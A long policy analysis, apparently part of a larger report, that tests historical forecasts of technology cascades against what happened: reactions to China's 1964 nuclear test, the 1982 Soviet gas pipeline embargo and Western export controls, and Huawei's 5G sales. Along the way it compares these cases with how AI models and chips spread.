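Taiwan had the most to fear from a Chinese bomb and began a secret weapons programme in the second half of the 1960s. It bought a research reactor from Canada and worked on extracting plutonium from used fuel. In 1976 and 1977, after international inspectors had raised suspicions, Washington made Taiwan promise to stop the plutonium work and shut the reactor down for a time. Taiwan resumed the work in secret. In January 1988 a senior nuclear official who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, which then forced Taiwan to close the programme. Taiwan gave way because it depended on Washington for arms, reactor fuel and protection against China.

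#### Japan

Japan did not launch a programme. Its prime minister, Eisaku Sato, told President Johnson in January 1965 that he personally thought Japan should have the bomb if China did, but that the Japanese public disagreed. Johnson assured him that the American guarantee covered nuclear attack. Sato's government later commissioned a secret study, which concluded that Japan could build a bomb but that the diplomatic and political damage would be too great. In 1976 Japan ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Sato may have been bargaining as well as worrying, since Brewer and colleagues say that Japan used its nuclear pursuits partly as leverage for security commitments.

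#### Australia

Australian officials had tried to obtain British nuclear weapons in the 1950s. China's test renewed that interest, and Britain's decision to withdraw its forces from Southeast Asia strengthened it. John Gorton, prime minister from 1968, resisted the NPT and backed a power reactor at Jervis Bay that could also have supplied plutonium. His successor shelved the reactor in 1971, largely because of its cost, and a new Labor government ratified the treaty in 1973. Domestic politics explain much of this outcome, though Australia could also rely on its alliance with the United States.

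China's test therefore helped lead one government to build an arsenal, another to pursue a programme that the United States stopped, and two more to consider the bomb before deciding against it. A count of arsenals would miss three of these four reactions.

### Does proliferation cause proliferation?

By 2014, most scholars had rejected the nuclear domino theory because so few countries had built the bomb. In *Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?*, published that year, the political scientist Nicholas Miller re-examined how governments had reacted to China's test and found that more of them had considered following China than scholars believed. Only India acquired an arsenal in response. Miller argues that the others did not in large part because American officials foresaw the danger and worked to prevent it.

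In the 2015 paper, Miller says a domino effect occurs when one state's acquisition of the bomb causes a "significant increase" in the probability that another will acquire it. This is a much weaker claim than Kennedy's forecast. If a rival's bomb raised a country's chance of building its own from 2% to 10%, that would be a large effect, but nine in ten such countries would still not build one. Miller can therefore be right even though Kennedy overestimated how many countries would build the bomb. The choice of case also favours the theory, because the nuclear test Miller studies was unusually likely to provoke imitation, so it cannot show how often ordinary tests do.

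*Reactive Latency* (McKinney 2019) describes a 2010 doctoral dissertation in which Philipp Bleek looked for the effect across the whole nuclear age. Bleek used hazard analysis, a statistical method for studying whether and when something happens. For each year, Bleek compared the states that had not yet taken a given step, such as acquiring the bomb, to see whether those with a nuclear-armed rival were more likely to take it. Because scholars disagree about which states are rivals, Bleek used two lists, one with a stricter definition.

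States whose rivals had the bomb were more likely to explore building one, but no more likely to launch a weapons programme or complete one. These states were more likely to react if they had no security guarantee from a powerful ally, or if they had more money and technology.

Most countries that explored a nuclear weapons programme never acquired the weapons. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) lists 31 that explored one, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons.

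With only ten acquisitions, a statistical test could easily miss a real effect. Outside pressure could also hide one. If the United States pressed hardest on states whose rivals had just acquired the bomb, those states would launch fewer programmes than they would have without that pressure. Bleek's results are therefore compatible with Miller's, but they do rule out the idea that every state whose rival gets the bomb will get one too.

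McKinney's own study suggests that some states react by getting closer to the bomb without building it. It examines the ability to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, which is the hardest step towards a weapon. Thirty-one states have gained this ability. In many of the study's models, states with a nuclear-armed neighbour were more likely to do so.

### A danger averted or a danger exaggerated

If fear of a nuclear cascade led governments to prevent one through treaties, guarantees and threats, then Kennedy's forecast was self-defeating, and the low number of nuclear states does not prove that the danger was imaginary.

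The fear did affect policy. President Eisenhower had been willing to let some allies have nuclear weapons, and in 1957 he refused to threaten France with a cut in military aid to stop its programme. Kennedy opposed the spread more firmly, but he would not give up the Multilateral Force, a plan for a jointly run NATO nuclear fleet, although the Soviets said it ruled out a treaty. Miller argues that Washington could tolerate a friendly country getting the bomb as long as it didn't expect others to follow. If a friend's bomb might lead to an enemy's, Washington had reason to oppose any new nuclear state. After China's test, American officials dropped the fleet and concluded the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968.

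Other scholars think that the superpowers wanted the treaty to control their allies, or to stop West Germany and India in particular. Matthew Fuhrmann, in a roundtable published by ISSF, accepts that officials feared nuclear dominoes after 1964 but doubts that the year marked a sharp break, because some officials were already worried. Kennedy gave his warning nineteen months before China's test, which supports Fuhrmann's view.

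The argument that such measures prevented a cascade is strongest for states that were already moving towards the bomb and stopped because outsiders intervened, but only some of the candidate cases fit that description.

| State | Movement towards the bomb | Outside influence | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Secret programme from the 1960s | American pressure in 1976–77 and 1988 | Danger averted |
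| South Korea | Programme in the early 1970s, after an American troop withdrawal | Washington put the whole alliance in question | Danger averted |
| Japan | Secret study, no programme | American guarantee | Mixed; the public was strongly opposed |
| Egypt | Sought help after learning of Israel's reactor | Moscow would not supply a bomb | Mixed; Egypt also lacked money and expertise |
| Sweden | Advanced research in the 1950s and 1960s | No formal guarantee | Mostly exaggerated; Swedes turned against it themselves |

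Unlike Taiwan, India and Pakistan both built the bomb. India had no American security guarantee and depended less on Washington than Taiwan did. Pakistan depended on American aid, but during the 1980s Washington largely overlooked the programme because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

Wider studies also suggest that outside influence mattered. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) finds that guarantees significantly reduce an ally's tendency to seek the bomb. Guarantees are not always enough, however. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) notes that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all went some way towards the bomb while under American protection. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy) concludes from West Germany's history that a protector may also have to threaten to withdraw its protection.

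Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), finds that states that depended on the United States became less likely to pursue the bomb after Washington adopted sanctions policies in the late 1970s, even though the sanctions it imposed mostly failed. Miller argues that governments that feared sanctions gave up early or never started, so Washington imposed them only on the most determined.

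But the measures came too late to explain why the spread Kennedy predicted had not happened by his first deadline. The NPT entered into force in March 1970, and the sanctions policies followed several years later. The 1963 treaty that Kennedy obtained still allowed underground tests, and neither France nor China signed it. Bunk called the early NPT "more signal than barrier" because many states stayed out and it lacked effective verification. Alliances and private pressure were already restraining some governments, but most of those alliances were older than Kennedy's warning, so the warning can't have produced them.

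By Bleek's count, seven countries launched programmes without acquiring the bomb. Even if all seven had succeeded, 17 countries would have acquired it over the whole nuclear age, which is within the range that Kennedy gave for 1975. Anyone defending the forecasts therefore has to argue that the controls also discouraged many states from ever starting. Some probably were discouraged, but there are few records to show it.

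Pelopidas (2011) suggests why experts may have overestimated the danger. American experts and officials have long shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of nuclear history that shapes how they interpret the past and what they expect next. Someone who assumes that states naturally want the bomb will look for an obstacle to explain every decision not to build it, and will overlook governments that did not want it.

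Kennedy's numbers were probably far too high from the start, and American pressure probably still kept several more states from getting nuclear weapons, most clearly Taiwan and South Korea. Brewer and colleagues argue that the barriers to proliferation are now weakening as American influence declines and allies lose confidence in American promises. If the barriers weaken further and states still hold back, it will be less convincing to say that the forecasts failed because they prompted efforts to prevent proliferation.

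### How AI spreads differently

In the 2015 paper, Miller lists six ways one state's bomb can lead to another's. It can frighten a rival, confer prestige that other states want, strengthen officials elsewhere who already wanted the bomb, create a new supplier, show that the political penalties are bearable, or show that the task is technically possible. All six could apply to AI. For example, a strong model from a country with modest resources would encourage others, much as China's test did. But the two technologies differ in ways that affect how fast they spread and what governments can do about it.

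| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Every bomb needs its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium | A trained model is a set of files, and another copy costs almost nothing |
| Makers | Governments | Mostly private companies, many of which want foreign customers |
| Commercial use | Reactors have one, but the weapon has none | The same model can serve a bank, a hospital or an army |
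| Checking who has it | Inspectors can measure nuclear material, and instruments can detect most tests | Model files are easy to hide, and no explosion marks the arrival of a new capability |

The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI models is that models can be copied. Nuclear proliferation could stop at any government that did not want to spend years and a great deal of money on a bomb. Once a company releases an open-weight model, it can spread without any other government making such a decision, and nobody can recall the copies. South Africa could dismantle its bombs and let inspectors account for the material, but a state that deleted a model could not prove that it had kept no copy. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is therefore little reason to expect finished models to spread slowly.

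The nuclear record is a better guide to the ability to train and run the most advanced models at scale. That takes a great deal of electricity and large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, and governments can try to limit who gets them, though limits may also lead a rival to produce its own sooner. Inspectors could find a very large data centre from its power supply and cooling equipment. They would find it much harder to tell what its chips were computing, because the same chips can train a weapons-related model one month and run a shopping assistant the next.

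Commercial use of AI also makes it harder to persuade governments to accept an agreement like the NPT. That treaty offered governments access to civilian nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb, and inspectors could check that the technology wasn't being used for weapons by tracking nuclear material. With AI, the same model may be both the civilian product and the dangerous capability. A government that gave it up would lose something its businesses and ministries used every day, and a promise of military protection would not replace that.

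## The Soviet gas pipeline and Western technology controls: did allies follow?

A government can keep a technology from a rival only if the other countries that make it also withhold it. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Their worst quarrel over export controls came in 1982, when Washington ordered European companies to stop supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline.

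American officials had predicted that buying Soviet gas through the pipeline would make Western Europe defer to Moscow. They had also predicted that the allies would go along with an embargo once the United States, whose technology the project used, took a firm stand.

### How CoCom worked

CoCom's members were the United States, Japan and most of NATO. They had an informal agreement rather than a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet-bloc trade. They kept three lists of restricted goods, covering weapons, nuclear equipment and "dual-use" products with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and machine tools.

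CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so Washington could veto a French computer sale but needed every other member's agreement to add a type of computer to the control list. A member could ask for an exception by showing that a product no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. CoCom had no inspectors or courts, so each government enforced the rules under its own laws.

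In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the allies had settled on a narrow list of controlled goods. During the détente of the 1970s, members asked for thousands of exceptions a year, and as Washington requested more, the others did too. One American company sold the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

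In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway violated Western technology controls by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling equipment. A Leningrad shipyard used it to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had earlier refused to sell, but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar machines. This resembles one of Granovetter's cascades, except that the followers were abandoning the leader's policy.

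It is hard to tell how much the controls achieved. Lind and Mastanduno cite the economist Philip Hanson, who concluded that CoCom "probably" delayed Soviet military progress. They also cite an official who ran the Pentagon's export controls and credited the controls on electronics in 1978 with helping to give the United States a lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet buying and theft had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years in about a decade. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from the Pentagon, which had a stake in the controls.

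The Soviet Union obtained much Western technology but struggled to use it. Managers at one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three counterclockwise turns. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system held the country back more than CoCom did.

### Two forecasts about Soviet gas

The pipeline would carry gas from Siberia to Western Europe. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* describes it as the largest East-West trade project up to that time, with deliveries of nearly 30 billion cubic metres a year for 25 years. European banks would lend the money, European companies would supply pipe and compressors, and the Soviet Union would repay the loans from its gas sales.

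According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, Soviet gas could have made up 30% of West German and French gas imports and 40% of Italy's under the original plan. But gas was only one of several fuels, and a CIA memorandum of July 1981, in the Reagan Library's *Pipeline* file, estimated that the new gas would meet less than 3% of Western Europe's energy needs.

The feared result was "Finlandization". After the Second World War, Finland had kept its democracy and market economy but avoided foreign policies that might anger its Soviet neighbour. At a National Security Council meeting on 9 July 1981, Jeane Kirkpatrick, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned that the pipeline would push Europe the same way. She pointed out that 300,000 West German jobs already depended on trade with the East (minutes in Reagan Library, *NSC 00017 09 July 81 (2)*).

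Officials disagreed about how the gas trade would give Moscow influence. Robert Schweitzer, a general on the council's staff, worried more about Soviet spending than about a cut-off. He expected Moscow to use its earnings to buy from European companies, which would then press their governments for friendly relations. "Russian money will soon change the politics of those countries", he predicted. The CIA thought that Moscow needed the revenue too much to use gas as a blunt weapon, but could still exert "subtle political pressure".

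According to the Heritage Foundation's *Is the Soviet Gas Pipeline a Steel Noose?*, European leaders answered that the Soviet Union had been a more reliable supplier than the Middle East and that trade would make relations more stable.

The cabinet was split over whether the allies would obey. At the July meeting, Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, argued that leadership did not mean adding up the allies' opinions and then admitting defeat. "You decide what is needed and you do it," he said. In a paper from the previous day, staff judged that Europe was at least as likely to react with respect and caution as with resentment.

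Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, had already asked the Europeans to drop the project, but they had carried on. The minutes of an October 1981 meeting, in the Reagan Library's *NSC 00023 10/16/1981* (2022), record him warning that the allies "will tell us to go to hell" if Washington demanded a total ban. Earlier in the meeting, Weinberger's deputy, Frank Carlucci, had argued that nobody could know what the allies would do until the United States set an example.

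The United States had so far set a poor example. In April 1981 President Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union, which Haig said freed three-quarters of American trade with the country. In July the government also licensed the sale of 200 American pipelaying machines. At the October meeting Reagan asked for a paper listing what the United States would stop selling, where the Soviets would get it instead, and what they could not get elsewhere. After three meetings on the subject, his advisers had still not given him one.

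### The embargo and the European response

In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law to crush the Solidarity trade union. Reagan blamed Moscow and on 30 December banned American companies from selling it oil and gas equipment. The ban stopped General Electric from shipping rotors, the spinning cores of the turbines that would push gas along the pipeline. European companies were building these turbines under General Electric licences, and most relied on American rotors, but the French company Alsthom-Atlantique was licensed to make its own.

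The ban would therefore work only if it covered foreign companies too. In February 1982 the State Department warned that extending it to them would be "extremely divisive" and that the legal authority over licensees was "murky", according to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982). The Commerce Department's specialists thought a wider ban had a much better chance of delaying or blocking the pipeline, but they expected strong allied objections and warned that foreign customers might turn to suppliers outside the United States.

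On 18 June 1982, Reagan chose the wider ban, which covered the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and any equipment made abroad under American licences. A former American diplomat, in an oral history from ADST, called the internal debate before the decision "huge and bloody". Reagan's statement, published by the Reagan Library (1982), gave the aim as "reconciliation in Poland" and did not mention European dependence on gas. Haig resigned a week later, partly because of the decision.

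The new rules applied American law to companies in other countries and affected contracts those companies had already signed. All four main supplier countries resisted.

| Country | Main companies affected | Government's response | First American penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Dresser France, Creusot-Loire | Ordered the companies to deliver | August 1982 |
| Britain | John Brown | Ordered companies to ignore the ban | September 1982 |
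| Italy | Nuovo Pignone, a state-owned company | Said that it would honour the contracts | September 1982 |
| West Germany | AEG-Kanis | Backed the contracts but left delivery to the companies | October 1982 |

Dresser France belonged to a Texas company, which told it to stop work. The French government then legally compelled it to deliver, and the freighter *Borodine* left Le Havre with the first compressors in late August. Washington could control a foreign subsidiary through its American parent, but only until the subsidiary's own government intervened.

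Britain's refusal was the most telling, because Margaret Thatcher was Reagan's closest ally in Europe and disliked the Soviet Union as much as he did. In *Russia's economic lifeline*, Nahaylo (1982) reported in early August that her government had become the latest to tell companies to disregard the embargo. Thatcher said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." A report of 1 September in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes a freighter at Glasgow preparing to load six John Brown turbines, the first of 21 on order. John Brown had several American subsidiaries that Washington could punish, but the British government ordered it to ship the turbines anyway.

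Washington barred the companies from receiving American goods and technology, then quickly narrowed the penalties. Another Papers Past report, from 3 September, quotes an official denying that this was a retreat. The Europeans could also easily answer American criticism of their trade with Moscow, because at the end of July Reagan had offered to extend the US grain agreement with the Soviet Union for another year.

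George Shultz, Haig's successor, negotiated an end to the dispute. On 13 November 1982 Reagan lifted the sanctions and announced that the allies had agreed to study their energy security, tighten CoCom's controls and coordinate their lending to the Soviet Union. He said they would also sign no new Soviet gas contracts while the energy study was under way. France immediately denied joining any such agreement. The existing contracts remained in force, and the Soviet Union had the pipeline ready by early 1984.

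The forecast that allies would obey the technological leader failed in all four countries. Evidence against it was available nine months before the wider ban, when Haig told Reagan in September 1981 that the British had already refused to join an embargo on turbines. In the forecast's defense, Washington acted late and inconsistently, and a firm line in 1979, before anyone had signed a contract, might have worked better.

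Washington got part of what it wanted. In 1983 the members of the International Energy Agency, a group of oil-importing countries, agreed to avoid undue dependence on any one gas supplier, and European buyers later signed a large contract for Norwegian gas. In December 1981 Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, wrote that officials all agreed on the need to stop a planned second line of the pipeline, and the second line did not go ahead. Falling demand probably mattered more than diplomacy. According to the CIA's 1981 memorandum, forecasters had already cut their estimate of Western Europe's energy use in 1990 by almost 4 million barrels of oil a day.

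### Did the gas buyers defer to Moscow?

In December 1979 NATO decided to counter new Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe by placing 572 American nuclear missiles there, unless talks with Moscow made this unnecessary. Stopping the deployment became one of the Soviet Union's main aims in Europe. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited Bonn two months before the West German election of March 1983 to argue against the missiles, and that October more than a million people demonstrated in Western Europe. Moscow had strong reason that year to use any influence its gas contracts gave it.

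The parliament of West Germany, the largest customer, voted to accept the missiles by 286 to 226 on 22 November 1983, and the first parts arrived the next day. Italy, another buyer, also took missiles. France was not asked to host any, but President Mitterrand argued for the deployment in the West German parliament in January 1983, a year after France had signed its gas contract.

The governments most hesitant about the deployment bought no Soviet gas. The Netherlands, a major gas exporter, put off its decision until 1985, and Denmark's parliament repeatedly objected. Domestic politics explain these differences better than gas purchases do.

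The missiles are a strong test of Schweitzer's version of the forecast, because hundreds of thousands of jobs already depended on Eastern trade. They are a weaker test of dependence on gas, because the new pipeline was not yet delivering any, although West Germany had been buying Soviet gas for a decade. Deliveries rose over the rest of the 1980s, and no customer left NATO or moved towards neutrality.

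European governments wanted the Soviet pipeline before they depended on it, and they refused to cancel it for their own reasons, including unemployment and the principle that Washington could not make law for their companies. A defender of the forecast could still point out that during the embargo Western Europe sided with a Soviet project against the United States, its protector, which shows that trade affected European trade policy.

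#### Russian gas in 2022

By 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports and more than half of Germany's. When Russian forces seized Crimea, the Washington Times (2014) argued that the warnings of 1981 had been right, because dependence on Russian energy had muted the West's response. In 2015 European companies agreed to build Nord Stream 2, another pipeline from Russia to Germany. This episode is the best evidence that dependence restrains governments, and it may have led Vladimir Putin to expect a mild reaction when he invaded the rest of Ukraine.

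After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union sanctioned Russian banks, coal and most oil, but did not ban pipeline gas, because several members could not do without it. Hungary resisted energy sanctions and arranged to buy extra Russian gas. Moscow then cut off gas to one customer after another, a step the CIA had thought unlikely in 1981, and stopped Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany, at the end of August. Prices soared, and governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting households and businesses.

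Yet the customers did not side with Russia. Germany suspended Nord Stream 2 two days before the invasion and later sent Ukraine heavy weapons. Finland, long used as the standard example of deference to Moscow, imported nearly all its gas from Russia, although gas was a small part of its energy supply. It applied to join NATO on 18 May 2022, and Russia stopped the gas three days later. Within about a year of the invasion, the European Union had replaced most of its Russian pipeline gas.

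The prediction of political alignment therefore failed in 1983 and again, for nearly every customer, in 2022. A more modest forecast, close to the CIA's "subtle political pressure", was much more accurate. Dependence made governments slower to confront their supplier and the eventual break very expensive. Washington was right to warn about these serious effects, but they fell far short of Finlandization.

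### Why allies cooperated on some things and not others

The governments that defied Washington over turbines also accepted American missiles and kept most weapons technology from the Soviet Union. They did so because they too feared the Soviet army, which fits Walt's view that states ally against the power they find most threatening. They did not see a gas pipeline as a similar danger. Lind and Mastanduno observe that the allies usually gave trade more weight than Washington did, even with a common enemy nearby.

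Consultation also made allies more willing to cooperate. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, called in 1977 for an answer to the Soviet missiles, and NATO made its decision jointly two years later. CoCom members cooperated best when Washington generally deferred to its partners' wish for a short list. By contrast, the United States decided alone to widen the embargo in June 1982, which surprised its allies.

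Compensation might have helped, but the United States had little to offer in time. At the July 1981 meeting Weinberger suggested winning over Britain with defence contracts for Rolls-Royce, which stood to sell up to $600 million of compressors for the pipeline. Others proposed American coal and nuclear power as substitutes for Soviet gas, but the deputy energy secretary told Reagan that these would take eight to ten years, while the pipeline would take three or four. The Heritage Foundation's *Resisting Pipeline Pressures* proposed Norwegian gas, which would not have been available until about 1990.

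Pressure worked better when an ally had broken a rule it had accepted. After the Toshiba sale became public in 1987, Congress banned the company's machine-tool subsidiary from the American market for three years, and Japan strengthened its export law. The Japanese government could hardly defend a sale that violated its own commitments. In 1982, by contrast, the European companies had not broken any CoCom rule.

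Even successful pressure can drive customers away later. Washington now uses extraterritorial rules to limit sales of AI chips to China. Lind and Mastanduno warn that such rules give foreign companies a reason to design American parts out of their products. They cite the satellite industry, where American companies' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005 under strict export controls.

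## Huawei and 5G networks: the forecast that markets would tip to China

From 2018 Washington again tried to stop its allies from buying infrastructure from a rival, this time 5G (fifth-generation) mobile network equipment from China's Huawei. Kratsios and Smith both cite the episode as a warning about AI, so it matters whether the forecasts made at the time came true.

### What officials predicted

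In January 2018 the press obtained a National Security Council paper that proposed a government-built 5G network, partly because China had come to dominate network equipment. In April 2019 a Pentagon advisory board wrote that the country that owned 5G would set standards for the rest of the world, and that this country would probably not be the United States. William Barr, the attorney general, gave the fullest version of the forecast on 6 February 2020, in his *Keynote at China Initiative Conference*.

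Barr said that Huawei and a smaller Chinese firm, ZTE, already had 40% of the world market for 5G infrastructure, against 17% for Nokia and 14% for Ericsson. China was offering more than $100 billion to finance purchases in a market worth $76 billion, so customers could build networks with no money down. He argued that higher sales would pay for more research, while rivals with falling sales would struggle to keep up. A phone company's choice of supplier was "a one-time decision", because the company could not afford to tear the equipment out later. All kinds of industries would come to depend on these networks, and China could then shut countries off from technology they needed, a power against which he said American economic sanctions "would pale by comparison".

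Unlike most cascade forecasts, Barr's had a deadline. He said that "5G global territory and application dominance will be determined" within five years, or by February 2025. In a separate *Statement from Attorney General William P. Barr*, he described China as "well on its way to seizing a decisive 5G advantage". Outside government, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Huawei Is Winning the 5G Race* cited Huawei's deals under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

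### When a market tips

A market tips when one product's lead becomes large enough to win over even buyers who would otherwise prefer its rival. The economist Brian Arthur built the standard model of this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In simplified form, a buyer picks product A over product B when

a + r·nA > b + r·nB

Here a and b are what products A and B are each worth on their own to that buyer, nA and nB are the numbers of earlier buyers of each, and r is the value each earlier buyer adds.

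Suppose phone companies choose between Huawei and Ericsson one at a time, and each sale a supplier makes raises its value to later buyers by 0.5. Before any sales, half of the companies are thrifty and value Huawei at 10 and Ericsson at 8. The other half are wary of China and value Huawei at 8 and Ericsson at 10. A wary buyer picks Huawei once it is five sales ahead, because that lead adds 2.5 to Huawei's relative value, more than the 2 by which the buyer initially preferred Ericsson. After that both groups buy Huawei, and its lead grows with every sale. If Ericsson gets five sales ahead first, both groups buy Ericsson instead. When the two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, chance determines which supplier gets five ahead, but one eventually will, after 25 sales on average.

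If r were 0.02, a wary buyer would switch only if Huawei were more than 100 sales ahead, so a market with 100 buyers could never tip. The market also could not tip if r stayed at 0.5 but each group valued its favourite product 60 points above the other, because the lead would have to exceed 120 sales. In both cases, each supplier's share of the market would match the share of buyers who preferred it.

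A mixed case is closer to what Washington hoped for. If wary buyers prefer Ericsson by 60 points but thrifty ones prefer Huawei by only 2, the market can tip only towards Ericsson, because an Ericsson lead of five would win over the thrifty buyers but no possible Huawei lead would win over the wary ones.

Arthur also found that expectations about what others will choose can strengthen lock-in. American officials who said Huawei was winning therefore risked helping it, because phone companies want a supplier that will still be in business in ten years.

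In mobile networks, r is probably small. Customers of a Huawei network can call customers of an Ericsson network because both follow common standards, so a Kenyan operator gains little if an Indonesian one picks the same supplier. A railway track gauge, by contrast, becomes more valuable as more connecting railways use it, as the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains. In 5G, the main gain from other buyers is the one Barr described, a larger research budget for the supplier. But operators like to have suppliers bid against one another, which gives them a reason to keep a weaker one in business.

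Barr's "one-time decision" is a separate argument about switching costs. These costs keep an operator with its existing supplier, whether that is Huawei or Ericsson, so they tend to preserve a divided market rather than tip it. Pascal (2025), in *Market Landscape*, reports that most operators whose first 5G networks worked alongside their 4G equipment kept the same supplier. But Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei had each won more than 20 customers for 5G that had not bought 4G equipment from them, so the decision was not always final.

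### Who bought what

*The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) uses news reports to classify the policies of 70 of the world's larger economies as of 15 October 2021.

| Position | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 6 | Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland, Romania, Sweden |
| Restrictions, or major operators chose other suppliers | 23 | France, Germany, India, Italy, Vietnam |
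| Open to Huawei | 23 | Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, South Korea, Turkey |
| Full use | 18 | Hungary, Indonesia, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Thailand |

The second group includes countries where operators chose Nokia or Ericsson without any government order, so the table overstates official resistance. Even the bans are open to interpretation. *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma*, a study of Japan, Britain and Germany, describes how each government avoided an explicit or definitive decision but still made Huawei's participation less likely.

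Canada banned Huawei in May 2022, two months after Turkey's main telecoms company signed a 5G agreement with it. In July 2024 Germany and its operators agreed to remove Chinese equipment from the core of their 5G networks, which routes the traffic, by the end of 2026, but much of the radio hardware could stay. Malaysia chose Ericsson to build its first 5G network. American and European diplomats then warned it about using Huawei in the second, according to PRIO, a Norwegian research institute, but the company building that network later signed preliminary agreements with Huawei and ZTE.

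Market shares are a clearer measure of whether the global market tipped to China. The figures below come from Pascal, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, and cover revenue from radio access networks, which are the masts, antennas and processors that connect phones to the core network.

| Supplier | World, 2024 | Outside China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 34.2% | 20.9% |
| Ericsson | 25.7% | 36.0% |
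| Nokia | 17.6% | 24.7% |
| ZTE | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Samsung | 4.8% | 6.9% |

If Ericsson and Nokia sold almost nothing in China, these figures imply that China accounted for a little under 30% of the world market and that Huawei had about two-thirds of Chinese sales. The two Chinese firms had 46% of the market worldwide but only 24% outside China. Their worldwide share was somewhat higher than Barr's 40%, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Barr's deadline passed two months after the end of 2024, with Ericsson ahead outside China.

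Huawei has gained ground since then. By 2025 it had overtaken Nokia outside China, and it led in the Middle East and Africa and in Latin America, according to TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn*. It was third in Europe. But RCR Wireless' *Emerging markets drove global RAN growth in Q1, Omdia says* (2026) reports that Ericsson still led outside China in early 2026. Ericsson's share of the world market rose by about one point over the first nine months of the year, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell'Oro* (2026). TelecomLead's *Huawei Achieves 41% Global Telecom Equipment Market Share* gives a higher figure for Huawei, 41% in 2025, but it covers all telecoms equipment and includes China while excluding North America, so it is a poor measure of what third countries chose.

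Huawei's rivals still win business in some countries that never restricted it, which weakens the possible defence of Barr that the market would have tipped if Washington had not acted. Saudi Arabia was in the full-use group, but its operator stc recently expanded its 5G contract with Ericsson. *Ericsson vs Nokia vs Huawei vs Samsung vs ZTE* (Shabeer, 2026) reports that one operator in Brazil is using Nokia to modernise its 5G network in 14 more states. Huawei leads in both regions but has not driven out its rivals. These countries are the best check on that defence, but an imperfect one, because American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, which also affected its AI chips, could have weakened it everywhere. American policy probably cost Huawei a good deal of business in Europe, but a worldwide monopoly was unlikely anyway.

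Barr was right to doubt Open RAN, a plan to let operators combine radio parts from different makers. Other American officials hoped it would create American suppliers, but he called it "pie in the sky". In August 2025 *Omdia on resurgence of Huawei*, a post on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, judged that this hope had "failed badly".

### Alliances, threats, pressure and cost

In Christie and colleagues' study, the number of American troops in a country was the best predictor of its choice on Huawei. They estimated that a state with the fewest American troops had a 44% chance of using Huawei without restriction and a 2% chance of banning it. A state with the most had a 5% chance of unrestricted use and a 25% chance of a ban. States that bought more American weapons were also more likely to reject Huawei. Formal alliance or partnership with Washington had a weaker effect, and trade with the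 United States had none. The only trade measure that mattered was imports from China, which made a state more likely to accept Huawei.

This suggests that dependence on American protection mattered more than trade with either power. But the study tested security ties, national strength and trade in separate models, because 70 cases are too few to test many factors at once. Part of the effect of troops may therefore reflect wealth, since many countries that host large American forces, such as Germany and Japan, are rich. There are also exceptions, such as South Korea, which hosts more than 25,000 American troops but let one of its operators use Huawei.

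Fear of China is harder to separate from loyalty to Washington. Australia imposed its ban in August 2018, nine months before President Trump's order effectively excluded Huawei from American 5G networks, so it did not simply follow an American example. India is not an American ally, but it left Huawei out of its 5G trials in 2021, after a border clash with China killed 20 Indian soldiers. Poland and Romania are far from China and had good reason to please Washington, because they wanted its protection against Russia.

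Walt's theory implies that resistance should be strongest near China, but Christie and colleagues found that a country's distance from Beijing made no difference. Bangladesh, Kazakhstan and Thailand are all fairly close and used Huawei freely. Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira (2024) offer one explanation in *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior*, arguing that distance matters little for digital technology because a cyberattack can come from anywhere. They apply Walt's four components of threat to events between 2017 and 2023 and conclude that Western states engaged in "gradual balancing", which ranged from diplomatic coordination to bans and new partnerships against China.

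That conclusion fits Europe's slow tightening of its rules. But Papageorgiou and colleagues count following American recommendations as balancing, so a government that gave in to American pressure looks the same as one that feared China. They also focus on Western states, where balancing was most likely.

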